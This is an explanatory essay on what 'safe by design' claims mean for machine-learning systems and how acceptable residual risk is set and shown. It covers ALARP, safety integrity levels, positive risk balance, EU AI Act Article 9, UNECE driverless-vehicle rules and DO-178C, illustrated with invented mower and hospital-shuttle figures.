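# Safe-by-design claims for machine-learning systems: what shows that risk is acceptable

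## What "safe by design" means

Engineers call a product *safe by design* when its safety depends mainly on the choices of the people who specified, built and tested it, and only secondarily on the care of whoever uses it. The idea developed around chemical plants, machinery and aircraft. It now also appears in discussions of machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes partly from data rather than from a programmer's instructions. For example, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists "safety by design" among the engineering techniques that could help in assessing the risks of general-purpose AI, and describes it as an approach that puts user safety at the centre of design and development.

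Engineers who call a system "safe by design" usually mean that their measures have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Few mean that harm is impossible. Most of the disagreement is about how to show that the risk is acceptable, especially when the system includes a trained network that nobody can check line by line.

### Hazard, risk and what remains

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as the spinning blade of a petrol lawn mower. *Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it is. A mower that throws a pebble at someone's shin every summer and one that cuts off a toe once in a generation might have similar risks on paper, though few owners would see them as equivalent. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) count an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its effect on people is severe enough to pass some threshold, so a mower that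 cuts the grass unevenly has failed without making anyone less safe.

*Safety measures* are what designers do to lower the likelihood or severity of harm. On a lawn mower, they include a steel deck around the blade, a bar on the handle that stops the engine when the user lets go, and a sticker with a crossed-out foot. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all these measures. The term comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for people who write safety standards, as *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) notes. A mower that can still cut grass always has some residual risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, make the same point about nuclear power, where running a plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, however small. The maker therefore has to ask whether the residual risk is *acceptable*, meaning that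 it lies within a level that a stated criterion and a responsible body allow.

Parts wear out and break more or less at random. For example, a cable might fray on one mower in ten thousand. A *systematic fault* is built into the design and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions occur. If the designers routed the stop cable through a spot where wet clippings jam it, every mower of that model will fail to stop when wet clippings build up. Better steel or a second cable along the same route will not help. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic. A trained model's faults are also systematic, since it gives the same wrong output each time the same triggering conditions occur.

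A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British nuclear industry was the first to adopt the method formally, in 1965. A safety case for the mower would contain the list of hazards, the measures against each, the test results, and the reasoning that connects them, including a reason to believe that the cable does not jam.

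### Remove, guard, warn

Safety engineers rank measures for reducing risk. Guide 51 puts inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for the user. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) gives examples of inherently safe design from machinery, such as leaving off sharp edges or fitting a weaker engine so that the moving parts cannot go fast enough to do much damage. On the mower, inherently safe design might mean replacing the steel blade with a nylon line. The deck is a guard, the stop bar is a protective device, and the sticker and manual are information for the user.

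*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) spells out the assumption behind this order. A property of the product itself will probably keep working, but even a well-designed guard can fail, or somebody can defeat it, for example by tying down a stop bar with string. Users may also not follow the instructions.

Unlike removing a hazard, adding a guard leaves the possibility that the guard won't act when needed. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* identifies this failure, called omission, as a critical failure mode of any protective mechanism, since a mechanism that doesn't act reduces no risk. Under functional safety standards, the higher the risk, the higher the "safety integrity level" the mechanism must meet, and the more its developers must do to prevent omission.

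Lawmakers adopted the same order for AI. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) reprints a draft article that required providers of high-risk systems to eliminate or reduce risks as far as possible through design and development, to mitigate and control the risks they could not eliminate, and to inform users and, where appropriate, train them. The draft also required the residual risk to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole, under both intended use and foreseeable misuse.

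### Three claims under one name

People who call a system safe by design may be making any of three claims.

In its strictest sense, "safe by design" means that the designers have *removed the hazard* instead of controlling it. This approach follows Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, whose 1978 paper "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak" drew lessons from the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical works. A plant that holds less of a dangerous chemical needs less equipment to contain it. Engineers who followed Kletz usually list four methods: keep smaller quantities on site, substitute a less dangerous material (water and detergent for a flammable solvent), use a material in a milder form (a cold liquid instead of a gas at high pressure), and simplify the plant so that problems do not arise, instead of adding equipment to deal with them. They tend to say "inherently safer" rather than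 "inherently safe" because perfect safety is out of reach. The best time for such changes is during research and early design, because fewer are possible later and each one costs more.

The second and most common claim is that the designers have *reduced the risk* to an acceptable level through measures across the system's whole life, including removing hazards, guards, tests, monitoring and warnings. In *Risk Management Core* (2023), which concerns automated driving, the gap between a system's risk and the acceptable level determines how much the safety measures have to achieve. Feakins and colleagues add that the measures have to come from the development itself. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to deploy because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash", and that firing birds at an engine is one step among many. They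 criticise developers of advanced AI models who test a model at the end, find nothing alarming and declare it safe to release. They think no other safety-critical industry would accept that justification.

In parts of the AI literature, "safe by design" has a third meaning, which is that the system carries a *formal guarantee*. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) reserves the term for systems with guarantees that rest on mathematical or logical proof. The proof might cover a model's architecture or training process, the hardware it runs on, or its code. The paper reports that the most advanced AI systems had few formal guarantees of safety properties when it was written, and that a method for providing them might need more time or resources than existing methods. Its main proposal, "affirmative safety", is a version of the risk-reduction claim, in which a developer positively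 demonstrates that its activities keep risks below thresholds set by a regulator.

"Safe by design" misleads people when a maker means the second claim and the audience understands one of the others. For example, a maker may advertise a robot mower as safe by design, meaning that sensors, a blade brake and extensive testing have made injuries rare. A parent who thinks the hazard is gone may let a toddler play on the lawn while the mower is running, but the blade is still there, and the toddler's safety depends on a sensor and a brake working at that moment. A buyer with some computer science may instead take the phrase as a guarantee and think someone has proved that the mower will stop for a child. Any such proof would hold only for a stated property under stated assumptions, and nobody has a formula for "a child is on the lawn". *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop supported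 by the US National Science Foundation, finds that formal verification scales badly and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, because they have no analytical form. It also reports that testing is widely used but gives no formal guarantee.

The meaning also shifts in official language. When New Jersey began to regulate chemical plants for "inherently safer technology", it wrote its own definition and broadened the term to include passive, active and procedural controls. Kletz had distinguished inherent safety from these add-on measures.

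### What training changes

The robot mower needs to tell grass from feet. In practice, its developers would train a network on pictures to do this rather than write rules. They collect images of lawns and label each one "clear" or "obstacle". A *training* algorithm then adjusts the network's *weights*, the many numbers inside it, until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The result is a *learned component*, a part of the system whose behaviour developers fitted to data. Other parts of the mower, such as the routine that applies the brake, may be ordinary code.

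In the standard notation, which Varshney and Alemzadeh set out, the network is a function h that turns an image x into a prediction h(x), and a loss function L measures how far the prediction lies from the correct label y. With m labelled examples, training looks for the h that makes the average loss small:

(1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

Statisticians call this average the "empirical risk". Developers would like to minimise the expected loss over all the situations the mower might meet, but they cannot compute it because they do not know how often each situation occurs. Neither quantity is risk in the safety engineer's sense, because L only compares a label with a prediction. It assigns the same loss to a missed garden gnome as to a missed toddler unless someone weights them differently.

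Developers check whether the network has learned anything general by counting its errors on a *test set*, labelled images not used in training. The more closely these images resemble what the camera will see in use, the better the count indicates how the system will perform there. Makers therefore state an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the mower, this might be dry, fenced lawns in daylight with slopes below some limit.

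Varshney and Alemzadeh give three reasons why a low average error can still leave people exposed to harm. First, the training images may come from different conditions than those of use, sometimes in ways that nobody can find out in advance. Second, even images from the right conditions may include almost no examples of some rare situation, so the network's output there reflects the assumptions built into its form more than any evidence. Third, an average describes performance over the long run, but a given system makes a limited number of predictions, each of which may affect somebody. They therefore define safety as reducing both risk, where designers know the probabilities, and *epistemic uncertainty*, where designers lack knowledge that they could in principle obtain.

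Reviewers of conventional safety-critical software can trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code back to a requirement. For example, the mower's specification says that the blade must stop when the bar is released, and specific lines of code implement that rule. No single weight in the network implements "stop for a child". Every output depends on a great many weights together, and the same weights also help to recognise hedgehogs and hosepipes. If the network turns out to miss children in green coats, the developers have no faulty line to correct, so they add pictures and train again, which can also change how the network responds to all the other pictures.

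Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, divides the difficulty into opacity and what he calls under-specificity. Opacity is the inability to explain how a model gets from input to output. Under-specificity is a gap between what people want from the system and the concrete specification its developers work from. For example, "Recognise traffic signs in all weathers" is an intention, and a requirement that loose makes it hard to estimate how likely a system is to cause harm. Solving opacity would not solve under-specificity, because even a fully explainable model has to be assessed against a requirement.

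Test scores alone do not show that a system's risk is acceptable. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that a score is a property of a component, whereas safety belongs to the whole system, including its users and the organisation behind it. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. Suppose a robotic mower's camera takes ten pictures a second and its network classifies 999 in 1,000 correctly, so that it makes a mistake every hundred seconds on average. With that same score, the mistakes may be harmless if they fall in isolated frames and the mower waits for several frames to agree, but they could lead to a serious injury if they come in an unbroken run whenever the sun is low.

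### Four engineering strategies, carried over

In 2008, Möller and Hansson identified four design strategies from safety practice across many fields. Varshney (2016) looked for a counterpart to each in machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. He and Alemzadeh later developed these counterparts in more detail and applied them to surgical robots, self-driving cars and loan decisions.

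*Safety reserves* are margins that allow for uncertainty. A bridge can bear more than its design load, and the ratio of the load it can bear to its design load is its safety factor. For a model, let θ stand for whatever the designers do not know, such as how far the lawns in use will differ from those in the pictures. Let R(h, θ) be the expected loss of model h for a given θ, and R\*(θ) the lowest expected loss anyone could have achieved by knowing θ beforehand. The designers then pick the h that minimizes the largest value of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ) over all θ they consider possible. They give up some average performance to avoid a very bad result in an unlucky case. Varshney and Alemzadeh also treat fairness as a safety reserve, with a rule that expected harm to a protected group may not exceed, say, 5/4 of the harm to everyone else.

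A *safe fail* design stays safe when it stops working, like a fuse or a boiler valve. In machine learning, the counterpart is the reject option, in which a model that is not confident gives no prediction and a person takes over. Many classifiers treat a case as doubtful when it lies near the boundary between two classes. This works where training examples are plentiful. Where there are none, the boundary's position is nearly arbitrary, so a model can be confident about a case far from the boundary even though the training data contained nothing like it. Varshney and Alemzadeh would send every such rare case to a person, but they concede that this suits only slow decisions. A machine that must decide in milliseconds needs something closer to a dead man's switch, which stops operations in a reasonable manner.

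*Procedural safeguards* are measures outside the system's core function, such as audits, training and posted warnings. For machine learning, they can also include interfaces that steer inexperienced practitioners away from mistakes in setting up data and tests. Publishing the training data is another safeguard, because open-source code reveals little about a system whose behaviour comes largely from data.

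The remaining strategy, *inherently safe design*, fits machine learning least well. In engineering, the example is an airship that doesn't use hydrogen. For a trained model, Varshney and Alemzadeh propose using models that people can read and leaving out input features that have no causal connection with the outcome. In a project to predict which IBM employees would resign, they insisted on readable decision rules, which let them see that some features reflected contract terms requiring staff of an acquired company to stay for a fixed period. The pattern predicted well on past data but would not hold in future. In their view, adding an explanation to an unreadable model afterwards does not qualify, because the explanation is not the rule that produces the predictions. They knew of no self-driving car that met this standard.

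Reading the rules is useful, but it is weaker than what Kletz had in mind. It lets someone find and remove a bad pattern, but it does nothing about patterns the reader overlooks, and it leaves the hazard in place. Ziosi and colleagues consider filtering the training data so that a model never acquires a dangerous ability, which they also see as similar to inherently safe design. This is closer to the original idea, because a model cannot leak what it has not learned. However, the evidence they cite is mixed. Filtering may reliably keep a model from learning complex subjects in science and engineering, but simpler tendencies such as toxic language seem to survive it. Filters also make errors, and whether a text is harmful often depends on context.

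The simplest way to remove a hazard from a machine-learning system may have little to do with the model. If a robot mower's cutter is too weak to break skin, the network's mistakes may damage the lawn but won't cut anyone. Kroll and colleagues recommend designs like this, where the hazard is absent and there is less risk to control, and they think current AI research gives them too little attention. Such designs are not always possible. A car cannot carry people at speed without kinetic energy, and a diagnostic tool that had no influence on treatment would be useless.

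### The claim and its blanks

For most systems, then, the claim on offer is the one about reduced risk, and it helps to write it out with its blanks showing: *this system, in this domain, with these measures, has a residual risk below this level, and the evidence supports that with this much confidence.*

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which draws on the US Department of Defense's principles for AI, has a top-level claim with nearly the same structure: within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes and introduce no unacceptable risks over its whole lifecycle. The claim leaves others to specify the measures and the level of risk, and the paper defines confidence separately.

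A hypothetical mower maker might complete the sentence like this: "The mower with software version 4.2, on dry, fenced lawns in daylight, with its camera, bump sensor and blade brake in working order, causes fewer than one serious injury in ten million hours of mowing, and the evidence supports that figure with 95 per cent confidence." Each part of this claim can fail on its own. The claim does not cover version 4.3, which is a different system, or a lawn at dusk, which is outside the domain. If owners can disconnect the brake, the maker cannot count on it as a safety measure.

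The two blanks people most often confuse are the level, which describes the mower's risk, and the confidence, which describes how well anyone knows that risk. Two makers could both claim one injury in ten million hours, one after watching a large fleet for years and the other after studying the drawings. Habli makes confidence part of the meaning of AI safety because freedom from unacceptable risk is rarely certain, and how sure anyone can be depends on the protective measures, the known uncertainties and the underlying assumptions.

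There are four main views of what shows that a system's risk is acceptable, and a maker can draw on several at once. The first is that makers should follow a disciplined development process, with records from specification, data collection, training and testing to show that competent people did the right things in the right order. The second is that they should present an explicit safety argument that sets out why the evidence supports the conclusion, so that an outsider can attack it. People who distrust both would rather judge safety by measured outcomes, counting injuries, failures and hours of use. The fourth view is that designers should build the system so that a simpler part, which they can verify by older methods, keeps people safe when the network is wrong, and nobody has to establish much about the learned component.

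## Setting an acceptable level of risk

A safety claim depends on a maximum acceptable level of risk, which someone has to choose because it can't be derived from the system itself. Engineers and regulators use several criteria, which differ mainly in what they compare the risk with: a number fixed in advance, the cost of reducing the risk further, the record of an existing system, the benefit of the product, or a person doing the same job. The maker needs different proof for each criterion, and a system that satisfies one can fail another.

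### From a target to a detector

An invented example shows what a level does once somebody has chosen it. A driverless shuttle carries patients and visitors around a hospital campus at up to 20 km/h. Its operator has decided that it may hit a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours of driving. On this campus, a pedestrian steps out in front of a shuttle about once in 1,000 hours. Safety engineers call each such occasion a *demand*, because the braking function has to act. Ten million hours contain 10,000 demands, and only one of them may end in a collision:

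(1 collision per 10,000,000 hours) ÷ (1 demand per 1,000 hours) = 1 failure per 10,000 demands

In the braking function, a learned detector recognises people in the camera images, ordinary software decides to brake, and the brakes stop the wheels. The engineers give half of the permitted failures to the detector, which may therefore miss a pedestrian in at most one of every 20,000 demands. The other half covers everything else.

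That split is a judgement, and the engineers could allow the detector a larger share of the failures if they trusted the brakes more. The calculation also cautiously assumes that every failure causes a collision, although some pedestrians will jump back. The allowed failure rate depends heavily on the route. Outside a school, where someone might step out once in 100 hours, the braking function could fail only once in 100,000 demands and the detector only 5 times in a million. A detector that just met the campus target would miss the school target by a factor of ten, with no change in its weights. The calculation doesn't justify choosing 10 million hours over 1 million or 100 million.

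### Fixed numbers

Aviation regulators expect each kind of system failure that could bring down a large airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. According to the guidance behind the rule, airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures accounted for roughly a tenth of these. Regulators guessed that an aircraft has about a hundred distinct ways for its systems to cause a catastrophe, and they set the limit by dividing the rate of one accident per 10 million hours equally among them.

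Engineers can also take the death rate from all causes as a baseline and require that a new machine not raise it significantly. This criterion, called *minimum endogenous mortality*, tends to produce very low permitted failure rates, which may be hard to meet with a learned component.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety functions, uses bands instead of a single figure. Engineers estimate the risk without the safety function and compare it with the risk they can tolerate. The gap determines which of four safety integrity levels the function must meet, and each level is about ten times stricter than the one below. A level 1 function that acts on demand may fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands, and a level 4 function between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000. For functions that work continuously, the bands run from one dangerous failure in 100,000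 hours at the lenient end of level 1 to one in a billion hours at the strict end of level 4.

The shuttle's detector, at one miss in 20,000 demands, would fall within level 4. The comparison is only rough, because the standard's on-demand bands apply only to functions needed no more than about once a year, and a shuttle in daily service brakes for pedestrians more often. Still, it shows how demanding an ordinary-sounding target is for a camera and a network. Engineers can calculate such a figure for a valve or a relay from the failure rates of parts, but the maker of a network has to get it some other way.

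### As low as reasonably practicable

Under British law, whether a risk is acceptable depends on what it would cost to reduce it further. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to keep work safe "so far as is reasonably practicable", and engineers call the resulting criterion ALARP, for *as low as reasonably practicable*. In a 1949 case against the National Coal Board, the court had ruled that an employer must avert a risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. To show that a risk meets this criterion, the maker lists the further measures it considered, with the cost and benefit of each and the reason for each rejection.

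Suppose an early version of the shuttle hits a pedestrian once in 4 million hours, and an extra sensor would halve that rate. Fifty shuttles running 4,000 hours a year for ten years drive 2 million hours. Over that time the operator should expect 0.5 collisions without the sensor, which would prevent 0.25 of them. If the operator values preventing one collision at £2 million, the gain is £500,000. At £4,000 per shuttle, the sensors cost £200,000, and the operator has to fit them. At £20,000 each, they cost £1 million, twice the gain. They would then fail a plain cost-benefit test, but an inspector could reasonably say that double is not *grossly* disproportionate. There is no agreed ratio of cost to gain that counts as grossly disproportionate, and many people object to putting a price on a collision at all.

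The measures needed to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) change as technology does. If a developer left out a sensor because of its price, that argument no longer holds once the price falls enough. This suits machine learning, where any fixed list of measures would soon be out of date.

A system can satisfy ALARP and still be dangerous. If the best traffic-sign reader anyone can build at a sensible cost misses one stop sign in 200, its maker has done everything practicable, but a car that relied on it would regularly drive through junctions where others had right of way. That risk would exceed any serious numerical limit. The British safety regulator therefore also uses two limits. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable whatever the benefits, and the regulator does not usually ask for further reductions once a risk is below the lower limit.

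### Existing systems and benefits

French railway engineers require a new system to be *globalement au moins aussi bon* (at least as good overall) as the one it replaces. To show this, the maker needs a comparable system with a known safety record. One usually exists for new signalling equipment, but often not for a neural network that takes over a driver's visual tasks, because no earlier machine did them.

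*Positive risk balance* avoids the problem by comparing the machine with people. ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report on automated driving, includes in the concept an expectation that automated vehicles will cause fewer crashes on average than human drivers. The manufacturer has to produce a crash rate for its vehicles and one for human drivers, covering the same kinds of road and the same kinds of crash. The human rate includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it is easier to beat than most people imagine when they hear "safer than a human".

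Under ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, a manufacturer can go ahead with a device whose residual risk exceeds the manufacturer's own criteria if further reduction is not practicable and the medical benefit outweighs the risk. An implanted defibrillator may be worth having even if it occasionally shocks a patient for no reason, because it can also restart that patient's heart. The manufacturer needs clinical evidence of the benefit as well as an estimate of the risk. This reasoning is easiest to accept when the person exposed to the risk also receives the benefit, which is not true of a pedestrian on the hospital campus who never rides the shuttle.

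European regulators and standards writers have argued for years about whether manufacturers may consider cost when deciding how far to reduce risk. EU medical device law tells manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible" without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. According to *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, the European Commission objected in 2010 that ISO 14971 treated this duty much like ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable). ISO then clarified that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew when they had reduced risk enough. Some consultants told clients to keep their cost calculations in a separate document, so the ban seems to have done more to hide these calculations than to end them.

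### The competent and careful driver

In June 2026, the vehicle-rules forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted rules for automated driving systems. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that manufacturers must demonstrate that a system poses no unreasonable risk, and that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The rules specify a "competent and careful human driver", which is a higher bar than positive risk balance because a careful driver has fewer crashes than an average one.

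The rules come in two versions. One is a technical regulation that countries such as the United States, Canada and China can choose to write into their own law, as the law firm Bennett Jones explains on Mondaq. The other, Regulation 185, binds countries that approve vehicles before sale, including Japan and the members of the European Union. Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months.

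Neither version sets a numerical standard for the careful driver. According to the session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, supported the technical regulation but told the US road safety regulator that the benchmark "lacks objective measurement criteria". The draft did not define the baseline or how to show that a system had reached it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so they need to know whether they comply. The Alliance asked for measurable criteria based on driving scenarios. It also wanted to replace a flat rule that the system "shall not cause collisions" with a standard of unreasonable risk, which is not numerical either.

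UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records guidance proposed by the United Kingdom in May 2026, under which each manufacturer would explain how it determines and applies the careful-driver benchmark. According to a UNECE summary of a related proposal, no single approach is presumed better. Manufacturers could compare the system with a reference driver, assess whether it behaves as careful drivers do, or combine the two. If they use crash data, they have to select and interpret it appropriately. This makes the benchmark usable, but two manufacturers could satisfy it using quite different ideas of a careful driver.

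A reference driver can be defined by a short calculation. Suppose a careful person driving the shuttle at 20 km/h takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The shuttle travels 5.6 metres before braking starts and 3.1 metres after, so it stops in 8.7 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 7 metres ahead, the careful driver hits them. An automated shuttle that also hits them has matched the benchmark in that scenario, even if it could have reacted in a fifth of a second and stopped in 4.2 metres. Under ALARP, the developer would still have to justify why it didn't.

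The Scottish Law Commission consulted on three safety standards for automated vehicles, each based on human drivers: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, and safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

### One shuttle, several verdicts

We can use some more invented figures to apply each criterion in turn to the early shuttle, which hits a pedestrian once in 4 million hours. The last column assumes that the operator has fitted the £4,000 sensor and that no other reasonable measure remains.

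| Criterion | Figure for comparison | One hit in 4 million hours | With sensor: one in 8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | One hit in 10 million hours | Fails | Fails |
| ALARP | Sensor saves more than it costs | Fails | Passes |
| At least as good as the existing system | No earlier driverless shuttle | No verdict | No verdict |
| Positive risk balance | Human drivers on the same roads: one in 2 million | Passes | Passes |
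| Competent and careful driver | The same, without tired, speeding or distracted drivers: one in 5 million | Fails | Passes |
| Benefit against risk | Value of the rides to patients | Depends on who weighs it | Depends on who weighs it |

An operator could truthfully say that the early shuttle was "safer than human drivers" even if it failed three of the six criteria. With the sensor added, the shuttle fails only the fixed target. The operator then has to improve it further, keep it off the road or argue that the target was too strict.

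### Article 9 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act takes its language from product safety but does not set an acceptable level of risk. The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the text in force, which applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible". Controls and information for users come next, as in the earlier draft. The residual risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

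The sentence does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable. In practice, the provider judges first, because it has to run the risk management system and choose the measures. The Commission's original proposal also let most providers certify their own compliance, with outside certification as the exception.

The drafts show how lawmakers disagreed over the acceptable level of risk. The Commission's version required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". The Commission took this phrase from the medical device rules but dropped their reference to the balance of benefit and risk, which left unclear whether a provider could ever stop because the next measure cost too much. Parliament wanted the risk to be "reasonably judged to be acceptable", weighed against the system's benefits, with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. The final text keeps Parliament's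 phrase "technically feasible" but omits "reasonably" before "judged" and the involvement of stakeholders. It also adopts the Council's proposal to limit the article to risks that providers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

The final version therefore leaves unclear whether cost counts. A provider could argue that the limit to reasonable mitigation lets it consider cost. A strict regulator could answer that the limit determines which risks the article covers, and that "technically feasible" makes no allowance for cost in dealing with those risks. The second reading is closer to the text, but it would leave providers, like device makers before them, not knowing when to stop reducing risk.

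Article 9 is more specific about testing. Before the system goes on the market, providers must test it against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. A limit of 5 misses in 100,000 demands would be such a threshold, although vehicles come mainly under separate EU approval rules.

A standard is meant to supply the details. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC put a draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), out for comment in May. It requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but specifies no acceptable levels. Providers must write a policy for setting the criteria, with separate procedures for individual residual risks and for the overall risk. Publication is listed for 30 March 2027. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the German edition of the draft, is open for public comment until 11 November 2026. If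 the EU later cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act.

Providers have time to wait for it because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The first date applies to stand-alone systems in listed uses such as hiring, and the second to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

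### Who should decide

The practical argument for letting engineers set the acceptable level of risk is that they know what the system can do, what another sensor would cost and which failures are plausible. The AI Act covers everything from exam marking to machinery, and no ministry could set a sensible failure rate for each product, let alone revise it as the technology changes. The draft European standard accordingly prescribes how to choose a level but leaves the choice to the provider.

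An engineer can estimate that a sensor would prevent an average of 0.25 collisions over ten years. Whether £1 million is too much to pay for that is a question about what people owe each other, and engineers have no special authority to answer it. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* similarly argues that judgements of acceptable risk unavoidably involve values, so regulators should give detailed guidance or take part in making them, and the people affected should have meaningful input.

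Those people have their own grounds for complaint. The operator earns money from the shuttle and the passengers get a ride, while the pedestrian gets neither and never agreed to anything. They may also face different risks from one another, which an average conceals. Suppose wheelchair users make up 5 per cent of the people who step out in front of the shuttle, and the detector misses one in 2,000 of them. If it misses only about one in 38,000 of everybody else, the overall rate comes to 5 in 100,000:

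0.05 × (1/2,000) + 0.95 × (1/38,000) = 5/100,000

The shuttle meets its target exactly, but it is 19 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user who steps out as it is to miss anyone else. A cap on the ratio between groups, like the limit of 5/4 that Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest for protected groups, would rule this out. Article 9 is less strict, since it requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups but sets no separate limit for them.

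Separate limits for each group take more driving to check. On this campus, a wheelchair user moves into a vehicle's path only once in 20,000 hours, so the operator would need about twenty times as much driving to see as many cases as it sees for pedestrians in general. Groups can also be divided further, into wheelchair users at night or children in wheelchairs, until there are hardly any cases left to count. This difficulty is a good reason for choosing a few groups carefully and staging tests with them, but a poor one for relying on the average, because the operator could know in advance that some groups face a higher risk, while the people in those groups could not.

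Critics' strongest objection, made against AI laboratories as well as carmakers, is that developers who set their own thresholds will choose ones they can pass. Defenders reply that developers must commit in advance. Article 9 requires thresholds to be defined before testing, and the draft standard calls for objective criteria and includes an annex on the evidence behind them. A company that has written down a threshold of one in 10 million hours cannot quietly change it to one in 4 million after seeing the results.

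Fixing the threshold in advance stops a developer from loosening it later, but not from choosing a lenient one at the start. The operator of a campus shuttle could write down one hit in a million hours, test honestly against it and pass. Someone outside the company therefore needs to see the figure early and be able to reject it as too lenient. Where regulators approve vehicles before sale, as they will under Regulation 185, an official can read the manufacturer's explanation and refuse approval. Where companies certify themselves, the first outsider to examine the threshold may be an inspector investigating an accident. Developers can reasonably propose the number, since they know the most about the system, but they should have to defend it before they build to it. The shuttle's operator would then have to defend its limit of one hit in 10 million hours to the transport authority, and to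 the people who cross the campus road, before anyone trains a detector to meet it.

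## The case for trusting a disciplined development process

A manufacturer can estimate how long brake pads last by wearing out a hundred sets. It would learn much less from running a hundred copies of the braking software, because every copy has the same systematic faults. People who trust the development process therefore examine how the software was developed. Each fault entered at some point, perhaps when an engineer misread a requirement or a contractor mislabelled a picture. A disciplined process makes such mistakes rarer and assigns other people to catch the rest. Because checking is expensive, the team checks most thoroughly where a failure would do the most harm.

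### How assurance levels work

The best-known version of this approach comes from aviation. Most developers of airliner software follow DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers first work out the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. The severity of that effect determines the software's *assurance level*, which determines how many objectives the developers must meet. One typical objective is that every requirement traces to code. For some objectives, someone other than the person who did the work must check it.

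| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | What tests of the code must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
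| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

The last column matters more than it may seem. For example, a warning should sound when an aircraft is on approach and its wheels or flaps are still up, but the programmer has typed "and" instead of "or", so it sounds only when both are up. A test on approach with both up runs every statement and gives the right answer. A second test, in cruise with nothing wrong, produces the other outcome. These two tests are enough for Level B, but they miss the fault. At Level A, testers must show that each of the three conditions can change the result by itself. That takes at least four tests, including one with the wheels up and the flaps down, which reveals the fault because the warning doesn't sound.

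These tests show almost nothing about a neural network. Its code mostly multiplies and adds, and processing a single picture may run nearly all of that code, whether or not the network's answer is right.

IEC 61508 applies the same principle with lists of techniques. For each of its four safety integrity levels, it marks a technique as recommended, highly recommended or not recommended, and developers who leave out a highly recommended one have to explain why. The 2010 edition has one entry for artificial intelligence, as a means of correcting faults while a system runs. It marks this use as not recommended at every level except the lowest.

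DO-178C warns that an assurance level does not give software a failure rate, and that safety analysts cannot use levels as they use failure rates for hardware. People often assume that Level A software fails no more than once in a billion hours because that is the limit for the functions it serves, but the standard does not claim this. Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate a rate for random hardware failures and compare it with the target, but for software faults they rely on the prescribed techniques.

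The main evidence for the approach is the safety record of aircraft. Airliners have flown with software approved under DO-178C or its predecessors since the 1980s, and defenders often point out that nobody has traced a fatal airliner crash to software that failed to implement its requirements. That claim does not cover crashes in which the requirements themselves were at fault. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, the flight-control software pushed the nose down because it was required to act on a single sensor, and the sensor was wrong. In 2005, a Boeing 777 climbing out of Perth pitched up sharply because approved software had started using data from an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier. The crew recovered, so the safety record also reflects pilots and backup systems.

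### Learning assurance, step by step

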